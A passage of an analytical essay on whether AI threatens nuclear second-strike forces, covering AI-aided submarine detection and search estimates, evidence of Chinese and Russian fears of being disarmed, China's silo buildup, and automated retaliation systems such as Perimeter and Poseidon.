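AI could help passive sonar by picking out fainter sounds. If sound spreads out evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), its strength falls with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance it is a quarter as strong, or 6 decibels fainter. Software that could pick out a signal 6 decibels fainter would therefore let a sensor detect the same submarine from twice as far away. Each sensor would cover four times the area, so a navy would need only a quarter as many.

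Sound conditions in the sea can vary by much more than 6 decibels, as measurements in *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) show. Off China's Hainan Island, the amount of sound lost as it travels through the water can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. In the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps missile submarines, shipping has recently raised background noise by about 10 decibels a decade. Under the simple spreading rule, a 10-decibel increase cuts detection range by about two-thirds, which more than cancels the gain from the software. Warming water also affects detection range, which *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found to be shrinking in most of the areas it studied.

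Submarines have also become much quieter. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated the range at which American sonar could detect a slow-moving Chinese submarine near the Miyako Strait, an exit to the Pacific about 250 kilometers wide. It put the range at 1 to 6 kilometers for a sonar array towed by a ship and 5 to 63 kilometers for a large array on the seabed.

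False alarms limit how much software can help. A sonar program may have to classify sounds as submarine or noise millions of times an hour. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten false detections every hour. Making the program less sensitive removes them, but it also hides the quietest real submarines. The program then has to link separate detections into a track, and it can easily join false ones into a convincing path. Better software cannot recover information that noise has destroyed, and Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

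Neural networks have improved some sonar tasks, especially when engineers combine them with models of ocean physics. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He calls the advance evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Navies are pursuing AI-powered sonar anyway, and the US Navy tested it for hunting submarines at a large Pacific exercise in 2026 (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*).

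### How long a search would take

Stefanick's example gives the hunters almost every advantage. Five missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometers of sea, roughly the area he assumes for either Russia's or China's patrols. Ten American attack submarines hunt them. The hunters know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 kilometers, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance.

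Each hunter searches a strip 20 kilometers wide at 10 kilometers an hour, so it covers 200 square kilometers an hour. If the targets stayed still, the hunters would find all five in 63 days. But a moving target can enter water that a hunter has already searched, so it takes about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any given target. The chance of having found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days.

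By the same method, if AI provided a 6-decibel gain, doubling the detection range to 20 kilometers, the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days would rise from about 10 percent to about 45 percent. Within three weeks, which is closer to the length of a crisis, it would rise from about 0.2 percent to about 3 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine within one week, a navy would need about 26 times the original range, a gain of about 28 decibels.

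Better sonar might therefore matter a good deal in a long war but very little in a short crisis. Ten attack submarines would also be a large share of the US fleet, which had 50 in 2022, divided about evenly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The attack submarines would have to follow each missile submarine they found until they had found the rest, because sinking one would warn the others. American missile submarines are even safer because they roam an area about ten times as large, so a search would take roughly ten times as long.

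A small fleet with only one submarine at sea is more exposed because it lacks the protection of numbers. In Stefanick's example, the two hunters assigned to a single submarine have about a 29 percent chance of finding it within three weeks, and doubling their range would raise that to 49 percent. These odds would worry a government that had no other nuclear forces, even though the example makes the hunters' task far too easy.

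An attacker can avoid having to search for submarines by following them from port, as the US Navy often did with Soviet ones. China's submarines seem most vulnerable today when they leave port. *RADM Brookes Testimony* (2026) reports that Chinese military academics worry about the high risk of detection at that stage. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could also detect submarines that have to pass through them.

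Following a missile submarine near its home port is dangerous. The submarine can lead its pursuer past its own side's seabed sensors, and aircraft and ships can then chase the pursuer away. Passive sonar also gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the pursuer has to maneuver to locate the target. This is hard to do quietly unless the pursuer is faster than the target.

### Could sensors everywhere make the sea transparent?

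Some researchers expect AI to change the search for submarines by combining data from many sensors. In an article for his London university, City St George's, David Stupples predicts that submarine hunting will shift from reacting to forecasting, as meteorology did, and that the oceans may become transparent by the 2030s. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues had earlier warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that the task of hiding submarines from new detection technologies "may be insuperable". Their argument is that a faint sound, a small magnetic disturbance and a slight change in the waves might together reveal a submarine, even if no single sensor could.

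Sending information underwater is difficult. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data and reveals the sender's position. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor argue that physics keeps the seas far from transparent, at least for now. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they think physics also sharply limits "kill webs", AI-driven networks of connected devices, so stealth will matter more than connectivity underwater. In O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), Jones described the problem as "how far, how fast, and how much" anyone can communicate with a distant underwater drone.

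No drone can follow a submarine for months, so each would have to hand over to another. Stefanick calculates that if drones could signal one another over 10 kilometers, a navy would need about 100,000 of them to cover 10 million square kilometers, plus many more in transit or under repair. Even 10 kilometers is optimistic, since a signal loud enough to travel that far could alert the submarine. Better autonomy would not reduce the number of drones much, because that number depends on how far they can communicate without being detected.

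Satellites can communicate easily, but they struggle to detect objects underwater. Radar can sometimes pick up the wake of a submarine moving fast in shallow water, but the signal becomes extremely weak when the submarine goes slow and deep, as missile submarines do on patrol. Laser light can enter clear water but not thick cloud, and clouds cover between half and four-fifths of the Taiwan Strait on average. Magnetic sensors work through both water and cloud, but the magnetic disturbance from a submarine falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor eight times as sensitive would have only twice the range. Ordinary magnetic sensors can detect a submarine at about 1 kilometer, and some developers claim 6 kilometers for quantum versions.

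Claims about existing networks need similar caution. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles, possibly published with state approval, describe a system that would cut the survival chances of enemy submarines to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London replied that it would need several layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds its targets make. China could build such a system near its own coast. Building it across the Pacific, where American missile submarines patrol, would be harder, and other countries would notice.

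Stefanick thinks new technology will protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, mainly because of this difference between home waters and distant oceans. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended areas near home, where they can lay sensors and mines, recharge drones and collect years of data for training AI. A foreign navy has to operate there in secret. Decoys also help the defender. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised a drone called Surrogat with a range of about 1,400 kilometers that can imitate a submarine, and even a recording played through an underwater loudspeaker can waste a hunter's time. Generative AI could make such deceptions more convincing, though Stefanick doesn't expect the improvement to be revolutionary.

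His conclusion that missile submarines should remain reliable for 20 years and beyond is well supported for large fleets, especially the American one. It is less certain for Chinese and Russian submarines if the United States commits enough attack submarines early in a crisis. Secrecy also limits what any outside analyst can know.

### If AI speeds up the research

These assessments mostly consider what AI could do with sensor data. AI might have a larger effect by helping engineers invent and build better sensors and weapons. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a 2026 essay by the blogger pimpale, makes this argument using a scenario set in the mid-2030s, in which the United States or China has a clear lead in AI and uses it to automate most military research and design. Many of the systems needed for a disarming strike rely on known technology that is too expensive or too slow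 to deploy at scale. If AI made these systems vastly cheaper, the leading country might be able to build them within two to five years, before its rival could respond.

In this scenario, an attacker striking without warning would have to find only a few submarines, because most of a country's nuclear weapons sit in silos, garrisons, ports and airfields in peacetime. Missiles fired from near the coast could arrive in less than ten minutes, before leaders could assess the attack and order a reply. Missile defences would then have to stop whatever survived, and pimpale considers these defences the most important part of the plan.

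Today's missile defences are far from able to stop every warhead that survives a first strike. By pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Suppose five enemy missiles survive, each carrying four warheads. If the defender fires two interceptors at each of the 20 warheads, about four will get through on average. In the essay, pimpale imagines thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in space.

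The essay expects AI to complete tasks lasting several days only in the early 2030s. That forecast may be too late, since by the end of 2026 models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Physical work is a bigger problem for the argument than the pace of AI progress. Engineers have to test a sonar in different seas and seasons, build and launch satellites, and fire interceptors at realistic targets. If such work makes up half of a ten-year programme, the programme would still take five years even if research were instant. The essay accepts in principle that development eventually moves only as fast as people can run experiments.

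The essay may also overstate how much AI would help the attacker. A rival that sees thousands of interceptors going into orbit can send more submarines to sea, move its launchers out of their garrisons or build more missiles, none of which requires equally good AI. Even according to the essay, a state can usually preserve its ability to retaliate more easily than it can build a defence. Secrecy would help the attacker, but a project of this size would be hard to hide for years.

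The scenario is also less relevant to a crisis than to a surprise attack in calm times. Once a crisis begins, states can disperse their launchers and submarines, and the attacker then has to find them. The most dangerous moment might come at the start of the crisis, when a rival with good sensors can watch the forces leave their bases.

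## Judging how vulnerable nuclear states believe they are

Even if the ocean hides most missile submarines for decades, a government that believes otherwise will act on its belief. Outsiders cannot observe that belief directly, because states keep assessments of their own weaknesses secret to avoid showing rivals where to strike. Analysts have to infer it from what officers publish, what governments declare and build, and what well-placed people tell foreigners.

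### Where the evidence comes from

Military journals offer the most detail. Kaushal and Dolzikova (2025), in *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, read them alongside policy documents and leaders' speeches. But officers can have reasons to exaggerate threats, since a bigger threat strengthens the case for buying weapons. One Russian article they cite, judging by its title, combines an analysis of American "rapid global strike" with a justification for developing aerospace defences in the Arctic. Officers also borrow ideas from abroad. Another article in the study's notes is about how American and allied commanders view the use of space. An American who reads such work may mistake ideas taken from the American debate for independent confirmation of it.

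Governments write official papers partly for foreign readers. In its November 2025 white paper, China promises to keep its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security" (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). A government that feared its forces were vulnerable might not admit it, since the admission could weaken deterrence.

New weapons cost money, so they show more reliably than statements do that something matters to leaders, but they don't show what it is. Geist and Lohn think Russia probably conceived of its Poseidon torpedo as a last-ditch means of retaliation, while Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon.

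Interviews let an analyst ask directly, but people may adjust their answers to suit the listener. Russians have repeatedly told American counterparts that precise conventional weapons threaten Russia's missile silos. They may well believe this, but they would also have reason to say it if they wanted limits on those weapons.

*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) discusses "mirror-imaging", in which Western analysts assume that Russian strategists think about deterrence the way they do. An American who thinks Russia's forces are safe may then assume that Russians think so too. Each side may also judge its own forces more harshly than its rival does, as the American official's complaint in the 1980s about ratings of Soviet and American mobile missiles suggests.

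### The New York Times review of Chinese studies

Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of the *New York Times*, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, both civilian and military, in an article the paper published on 23 November 2026. He also interviewed experts and former American officials, according to *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026).

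The central fear is that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, leaving too few to retaliate. But not all of the 100 studies were about this fear, so their number doesn't show how many researchers hold it. Some examined how AI could help China's own ballistic and hypersonic missiles get past enemy defences. A 2026 analysis by two military institutes covered the danger that AI would amplify false data, which is a malfunction risk.

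The most quoted finding comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing. According to Stanciuc's *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (2026), they wrote that the United States could shorten its decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less" by adding AI and other technologies to its nuclear decision systems. Their claim was about how fast Americans could decide, but the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) turned it into a more alarming claim about a limit on decision time in nuclear crises generally.

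Faster American decisions could still threaten Chinese launchers by leaving them less time to move. If a launcher drives at 30 kilometers an hour and a missile flies for ten minutes, cutting the decision time from 15 minutes to 90 seconds would shrink the area an attack would have to cover from about 490 square kilometers to about 100.

The 90-second figure is a forecast, though, not a measurement of any system. The "traditional" 15 to 30 minutes also appears to be the time available to respond to an incoming attack, which depends on missile flight time. A president planning a first strike would face no such deadline, and AI cannot make a president think faster.

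The people Buckley interviewed mostly supported the view that China is worried. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing believes AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security pointed to the American lead in advanced chips as another source of worry. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that the risks are a serious concern there. It is unclear which risks Sun meant, and this matters a good deal for comparing the two dangers. Stanciuc places the remark after Brown's comment about missile survival, while Noude places it after the study of false data.

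As Noude notes, the review contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already find Chinese missiles. Noude also does not explain how Buckley chose the studies or how many of them expressed the fear. The Academy of Military Science is close to the armed forces, so its researchers' views deserve more weight than an outsider's. But publication does not show that Xi Jinping has read the argument, believes it, or would act on it in a crisis. Showing that the fear is growing would also require comparing these recent studies with older ones.

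### Fear and ambition in the same journals

Other research on Chinese writing supports the finding that specialists are worried, but suggests that the worry did not begin with AI. In an article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, Alex Lewis Richter (2025) describes a long-standing Chinese fear of "non-nuclear strategic weapons". A scholar at China's National Defense University argued in 2018 that conventional long-range precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces because guidance and information networks had advanced since the Cold War. Another analyst the article cites worried that American detection and tracking would weaken mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can still hurt the other. AI would make this existing threat worse.

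The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) found a wider set of concerns in Chinese technical journals. Chinese experts wrote that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, intensify arms races and escalation, and make it less clear who is accountable. They were studying American advances while China pursued similar capabilities.

Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, which examines what China's armed forces hope to gain from AI. According to Annahar's *The rise of algorithmic war*, they analyzed more than 100 articles from Chinese military and academic journals, along with statements by military leaders, and concluded that Beijing sees AI as a direct path to matching or surpassing American military power. The sample is about the size of Buckley's, but with this question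 the dominant theme is ambition. Both findings can be accurate, because an officer who thinks AI will transform war has reason to want it and to fear an enemy who gets it first.

Purchasing records might help distinguish real concern from talk that is merely fashionable. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a report on thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. If AI-aided tracking worries commanders, such requests should include better decoys, camouflage against automated image recognition, and ways to jam satellites. They would at least show that someone wanted to spend money on these defenses, though public records would miss the most secret projects.

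### What worries Russian officers

Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. For Russia, they pointed to a "vociferous debate" in the military press about the country's vulnerabilities. Their example is a 2016 article whose title, in their translation, refers to the "dubiousness" of a non-nuclear disarming strike against Russia. It seems that at least some participants thought others were exaggerating the danger. The article was also about conventional weapons, so it is weak evidence of a belief about AI in particular.

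More recent scholarship gives a clearer account of the fear and gives AI a small part in it. Kaushal and Dolzikova argue that Russian worries about an American disarming strike became much sharper after 2017. The causes they identify are mostly missiles, warheads and missile defences:

- The end of the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles allowed the United States to consider placing weapons in Europe that could reach Moscow in about five minutes.
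- A new fuse made smaller American submarine warheads far more effective against silos, which freed larger warheads for use against mobile launchers.
- Better missile defences might stop the few Russian missiles that survived.

A. G. Semyonov, a former commander of Russia's air and missile defence forces, wrote in 2023 that missiles from nearby seas or from Europe would leave five to seven minutes of warning. He said Russian command would need at least seven minutes to respond. On this account, the danger is that an attacker destroys the command posts before anyone can give an order, and the attacker does not need AI to find them.

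The study also shows how a state can feel vulnerable because it overestimates its enemy's weapons. Kaushal and Dolzikova calculate that Dark Eagle, an American hypersonic missile, could penetrate about 15 meters of concrete. An older estimate, for a much heavier warhead, was 40 meters. Russian silos typically have about 30 meters of protection, so they would be exposed only if the older figure applied. Russian planners may be assuming a figure closer to that one.

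Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, described a possible attack on the country's leadership followed by strikes on its silos, but dismissed the idea that this could disarm Russia. He had an obvious reason to sound confident in public. Kaushal and Dolzikova suggest that Russia may feel secure for now while believing that the United States is trying to change that. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, likewise found Russian military thinkers worried about intermediate-range missiles in Europe and a larger American arsenal.

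AI features more in Russian political speech. Zatsepina reports that Russian leaders describe Western military AI as a direct threat and insist that Russia must catch up. Her study covers how Russians think about deterrence, not what AI Russia has put into its nuclear forces. A state could also fear falling behind in AI without fearing that AI will find its missiles.

There is much less evidence of how vulnerable India, Pakistan and North Korea believe they are. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that North Korea shows no sign of slowing its work on missiles, and that India struck deep inside Pakistan during their short conflict in May 2025. After that conflict, Pakistani planners could reasonably worry about conventional strikes, with or without AI. The prediction that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will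 find automation tempting is an outsider's inference from their weakness, not evidence of what either government believes about AI.

### Is AI behind China's new silos?

China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Zhang estimates that it now has 620, and the US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Since 2020 China has also built about 320 silos in three desert fields. This expensive buildup is evidence that Chinese leaders are dissatisfied with their old force, but it doesn't by itself show that they are responding to AI.

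The timing is evidence against that. Zhang, using Chinese-language sources, dates the decision on the new force's size to Xi's military reforms of 2015–16. China had designed its earlier force against the Soviet Union and had almost no ability to retaliate against the United States, then a near-ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. According to Zhang, China's leaders worried most that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could together defeat such a small arsenal.

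AI may still have influenced later decisions. Geist and Lohn reported in 2018 that the prospect of AI-aided tracking seriously alarmed Chinese planners. Its influence is hard to separate from that of the counterforce threat Zhang describes, because better tracking is part of that threat.

The Heritage Foundation's *China 2035* objects to any explanation in which China simply reacts to American forces, because China kept its arsenal small while the United States and the Soviet Union built enormous ones during the Cold War. Zhang's history answers this objection well for the later Cold War, when China measured its force against the Soviet Union and thought it had enough once it could hit Soviet cities. Still, the objection is a good reason not to assume that American weapons alone determine what China builds.

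Several explanations for China's nuclear buildup do not depend on fear. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes a forecast that China may reach parity with the United States within four or five years. Defense Priorities argues that Beijing wants Washington to recognize its deterrent as credible, which is partly a matter of status. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) asks whether China still puts nuclear stability first, given its declared aim of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system".

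Regional aims may also explain China's buildup. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, points to Chinese work on tactical nuclear weapons and to threats in state-affiliated media against Japan over its support for Taiwan. CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) concludes that a stronger nuclear force gives China more room to act in a conflict over Taiwan. But this doesn't establish China's intent, since weapons it built for protection might have the same effect.

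The explanations predict different behavior, at least in principle.

| Explanation | What China would favor | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided tracking | Decoys, tunnels, camouflage, attacks on sensors | No change in how China hides its forces as AI improves |
| Missile defence | More warheads per missile, decoys in flight, missiles that maneuver | The same growth even if the United States limits its defences |
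| Precise conventional weapons | Harder silos, air defences around them, bases far inland | New silos within easy reach and without protection |
| Status or parity | A visible arsenal close to the American one in size | A halt well short of parity |
| Regional aims | Accurate, low-yield weapons with ranges to suit Taiwan and Japan | Growth almost entirely in intercontinental missiles |

The silos are consistent with several rows of the table. Silos can be found without AI, so a state that had lost faith in hiding its trucks might well build more silos, as Russia seems to have done. Silos also use up an attacker's weapons. Destroying all 320 at two warheads each would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed.

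Missile accuracy is better evidence of how vulnerable a state believes it is. In *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, Ellis (2025) notes that China's older silo missiles are too inaccurate for counterforce, but that putting several warheads on each would increase the damage from retaliation. Doing so is consistent with worry about how many warheads would survive a first strike and get through defenses, though status could also be a motive.

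President Trump's plan for much larger American missile defences, announced in January 2025, may test Zhang's view. If Zhang is right, the eventual size of China's arsenal will depend heavily on what Washington builds. If the arsenal levelled off while American defences expanded, that would suggest Zhang is wrong. Growth would be harder to interpret, because China would also expand its arsenal if it were seeking parity.

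The evidence so far best supports the view that China did fear for its ability to retaliate, but that its leaders had already decided to respond to other threats to that ability before AI added to them. China would still have this fear without the threat from AI.

### Does a tracking system only need to look capable?

Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking an enemy's launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A state that could find every launcher would have an immense advantage, so its rival cannot safely ignore the possibility and has no good way to check it. The United States and Britain confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test by using aircraft to collect radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some senior American officials doubted it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that nothing comparable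 is likely to reveal a breakthrough in AI. A state without a working tracker would find it just as hard to prove that it had none.

A leader can fear being disarmed without being certain that a rival's tracking works. Suppose the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it does. Waiting out an attack would mean losing 90 percent of the retaliatory forces if the tracking works and 10 percent if it doesn't, for an expected loss of 26 percent. In the simple model of a leader facing an alarm, where a mistaken war is as bad as losing the whole force, this suspicion lowers the odds that the attack is real needed to justify launching from 10 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1.

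Some Russian analysts reason similarly. According to an article in Russia in Global Affairs, whether a technology stabilizes or destabilizes depends crucially on how large a threat it is perceived to be. The article cites American missile defence as an example of a rival appearing to seek unilateral advantage. Perception can also reassure a state. According to Geist and Lohn, a state that is confident it can fool the tracking software may regain trust in its forces, whether or not the software has improved.

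The main counter-argument is that nuclear states have lived for decades with doubts about whether their forces would survive an attack, and have not struck first. Kaushal and Dolzikova note that China long relied on an attacker being unsure of destroying its whole force, yet kept a purely retaliatory posture. After its border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China rushed a missile warhead into production before proof-testing it, and its military proposed tactical weapons to deter an invasion. In Zhang's account of those years, China was frightened and built weapons, but it did not fire any.

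The model can fit this record. If a mistaken war would be ten times as bad as losing the force, a leader with the same one-in-five suspicion would still need odds of about 38 before launching.

China's restraint offers limited reassurance. With a few dozen weapons, China could not have disarmed a superpower by firing first, so its vulnerability gave it little reason to try. It also had little reason to expect an American attack during the years when the two countries were cooperating against Moscow. A better test of the argument would be a state that has a large nuclear force, strongly believes a rival can find it, and faces a crisis in which an attack seems likely. Those conditions have rarely occurred together.

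Geist and Lohn's claim is therefore better supported for arms build-ups than for nuclear first strikes. There is fairly good evidence that a merely apparent threat can drive a state to build more weapons, and American missile defence is the clearest case. There is no known case of such a threat causing a first strike.

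## How fear of being disarmed makes malfunctions more dangerous

The fear of being disarmed can contribute to a war even if it never leads a state to strike first, because it can change how the state runs its warning and command systems. Some of these changes leave fewer chances to catch a false alarm, whether or not AI caused it.

### Five ways to protect a second strike

A state that doubts its second strike has five main ways to protect it, and it can combine them.

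| Response | How it protects retaliation | What it does to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| More weapons | More of them survive an attack | Leaders can afford to wait it out |
| Better hiding | The attacker cannot find them | Leaders can afford to wait it out |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before the attack lands | Leaders must act before any explosion proves the attack is real |
| Predelegation | Retaliation no longer depends on leaders surviving | More people can act on it |
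| Automation | Retaliation needs fewer people and less time | Fewer people can reject it |

Submarines and tunnels take years to build, while a state with working early warning can change its launch procedures quickly. A government that becomes frightened during a crisis can disperse its forces, but after that it has few options left except launch on warning, predelegation or automation.

The same software fault does more harm in a country that fears being disarmed. Suppose an unnoticed fault makes false alarms ten times as common, raising the chance of one from 0.1 to 1 percent per crisis. With the numbers used earlier, a leader who would lose a tenth of the force by waiting still waits when an alarm comes, so the fault does not lead to a launch. A leader who would lose half the force launches, so the chance of a mistaken launch also rises from about 0.1 to 1 percent. This is a good reason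 to judge the risks of AI within a country's broader nuclear posture, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* advises.

Fear may also lead a state to use more AI. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that a state afraid of being left behind may put more AI and automation into its nuclear forces, diversify those forces, or adopt launch on warning. According to Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), two Chinese researchers, Chen and Zhu, warned in a 2018 report for Tsinghua University that the resulting arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems.

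### Horowitz's argument

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a state is less likely to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces the more confident it is in its second strike. A confident state gains little from faster retaliation or longer patrols, so it has little reason to accept an unreliable system for them, but a state that expects to lose its forces might take the risk.

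The danger also depends on how accurately people judge the technology, and Horowitz expects their judgment to change in three stages. At first people trust the technology more than it deserves, and automation bias is at its worst. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews relied on a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, and fired on them. Then people trust the technology too little, often because accidents put them off while it was still improving. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading guns even though breech-loading and repeating rifles had matured. Finally, experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do, a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

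Not every technology follows this path. Horowitz gives the example of DVD players, which improved steadily without a period of inflated hopes. An accident can also set back adoption that had seemed settled.

A state that fears being disarmed has more reason than a confident one to deploy software before the calibration stage, when the software is least reliable and its users trust it most. Horowitz thinks the greatest risk comes when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has serious safety problems. Fear could also lead a state to deploy such an algorithm.

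Horowitz suggests that faster AI development might make accidents less likely and let operators gain confidence sooner. But each new model may have faults that the last one did not, so operators could keep returning to the first stage.

AI could create fear of being disarmed even in a state whose forces are safe from tracking. If AI speeds up conventional war, leaders may worry that they will lose before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this could tempt them to adopt launch on warning and predelegation. Time pressure also makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgments, which are less likely to catch a machine's mistake.

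### Do countries behave as he predicts?

Horowitz expects the United States to be cautious because it trusts its second strike, and Russia to take more risks because it has weaker conventional forces and relies more on nuclear ones.

The American record mostly fits this pattern. A 2013 US Air Force report, quoted in SIPRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), suggested that the service might never consider uncrewed aircraft for nuclear strikes, even with safeguards. Saalman found more public material on AI in nuclear and related systems for the United States than for China or India, but much of it concerns diagnostics, maintenance and testing rather than launch decisions. The United States also publishes far more than the other two, so the comparison is weak evidence of which country uses the most AI.

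Russia also fits this pattern, though its best-known uncrewed weapon is weaker evidence than it seems. His prediction that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will find automation tempting remains untested.

China's past is harder to reconcile with the theory. For decades China had good reason to doubt that it could retaliate after a first strike, yet its nuclear force was one of the most cautious. Johnson notes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that China keeps warheads separate from missiles and that there is no evidence it has predelegated launch authority. Horowitz could reply that China had few early-warning systems to automate in those years. But its leaders seem to have valued tight control over their weapons more than certainty of retaliation, which suggests that doubt about a second strike does not always lead to risk-taking.

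Horowitz and Johnson both argue that authoritarian leaders may automate because they distrust their own officers. Russia, China and North Korea are all authoritarian and all have reason to worry about American counterforce, so one cannot tell from these cases whether distrust or fear of being disarmed matters more. A democracy with a vulnerable nuclear force would be a better test. India might qualify, but Saalman found its officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI, and a 2022 Indian government report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear".

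### How automatic was Perimeter?

The closest historical case is the Soviet Perimeter system. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. In most accounts, rockets would then carry the launch order to the surviving forces.

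Sources disagree about how much Perimeter relied on people. Geist and Lohn think Soviet leaders rejected a fully automatic version. *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on declassified interviews with former Soviet officials, raises the possibility that the system was fully automatic, but also reports doubts about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the early 1980s, Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich visited Perimeter's bunkers, where a handful of duty officers might have had to decide whether to retaliate, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). His account is good evidence that at least one version relied on people.

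The officers in the bunker would not have been much of a safeguard, though, because they would have been cut off from the leadership, with little besides the system's own readings to judge by. An earthquake or a nuclear accident, combined with a communications failure, might have looked to them much like a decapitating attack.

Yet Perimeter may also have made false alarms less dangerous. An article in *Wired*, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, reports that Yarynich and another Soviet insider, Zheleznyakov, said its purpose was to stop their own leaders from launching too early in a crisis. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway can wait to see whether a warning is real. Perimeter also needed signs of an actual explosion, so sunlight on a cloud could not trigger it.

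Automation's effect therefore depends heavily on what triggers it. A system that responds to explosions gives leaders a reason to wait, whereas one that responds to early warning could turn a false alarm directly into a launch. Perimeter's calming effect also depended on Soviet leaders trusting it, so the doubts about its reliability matter.

Russia appears to have kept the system. According to Johnson, the commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. Geist and Lohn cite Russian media accounts that the system uses some form of AI, but these accounts do not establish what the AI does.

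### Poseidon and Sarmat

Russia's Poseidon torpedo looks like an extreme gamble on automation. SIPRI's 2020 study lists a reported range of 10,000 kilometers and a speed of 56 knots (about 104 kilometers an hour), so the torpedo would take about four days to travel its full range. That is far too slow for a disarming strike, which supports the view that Russia meant it for last-ditch retaliation.

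According to SIPRI, Poseidon is autonomous mainly because nobody can steer a long-range weapon remotely in deep water. Its autonomy is therefore weak evidence that Russian leaders trust AI or want machines to make nuclear decisions. But if Russia launched a Poseidon because of a false alarm, it would discover the error long before the weapon arrived and might still be unable to contact the weapon to call it back.

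Poseidon could also patrol near an enemy's coast for years, according to Horowitz, with nobody on board to notice a fault. He reports disagreement over whether the weapon exists and how close it is to deployment. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) still listed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing.

Sarmat is a better example of fear making a malfunction more dangerous, although the missile needs no AI. Geist and Lohn attribute Russia's return to large silo missiles like Sarmat to fear for its mobile launchers. Russia once planned to give up such missiles, which carry several warheads, under the START II arms treaty. On its own, a Sarmat silo would probably not survive an attack, so Russia would depend more on launching the missiles before they were hit, and an error in any part of its warning system would matter more.

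Russia has also worked on a defence called Mozyr, meant to make incoming warheads explode a short distance from the silo. If it worked, leaders could wait longer before launching. Fear for its mobile launchers may not be Russia's only reason for developing the Sarmat missile, since a missile with several warheads also helps to overcome missile defences.

### China's move towards launch on warning

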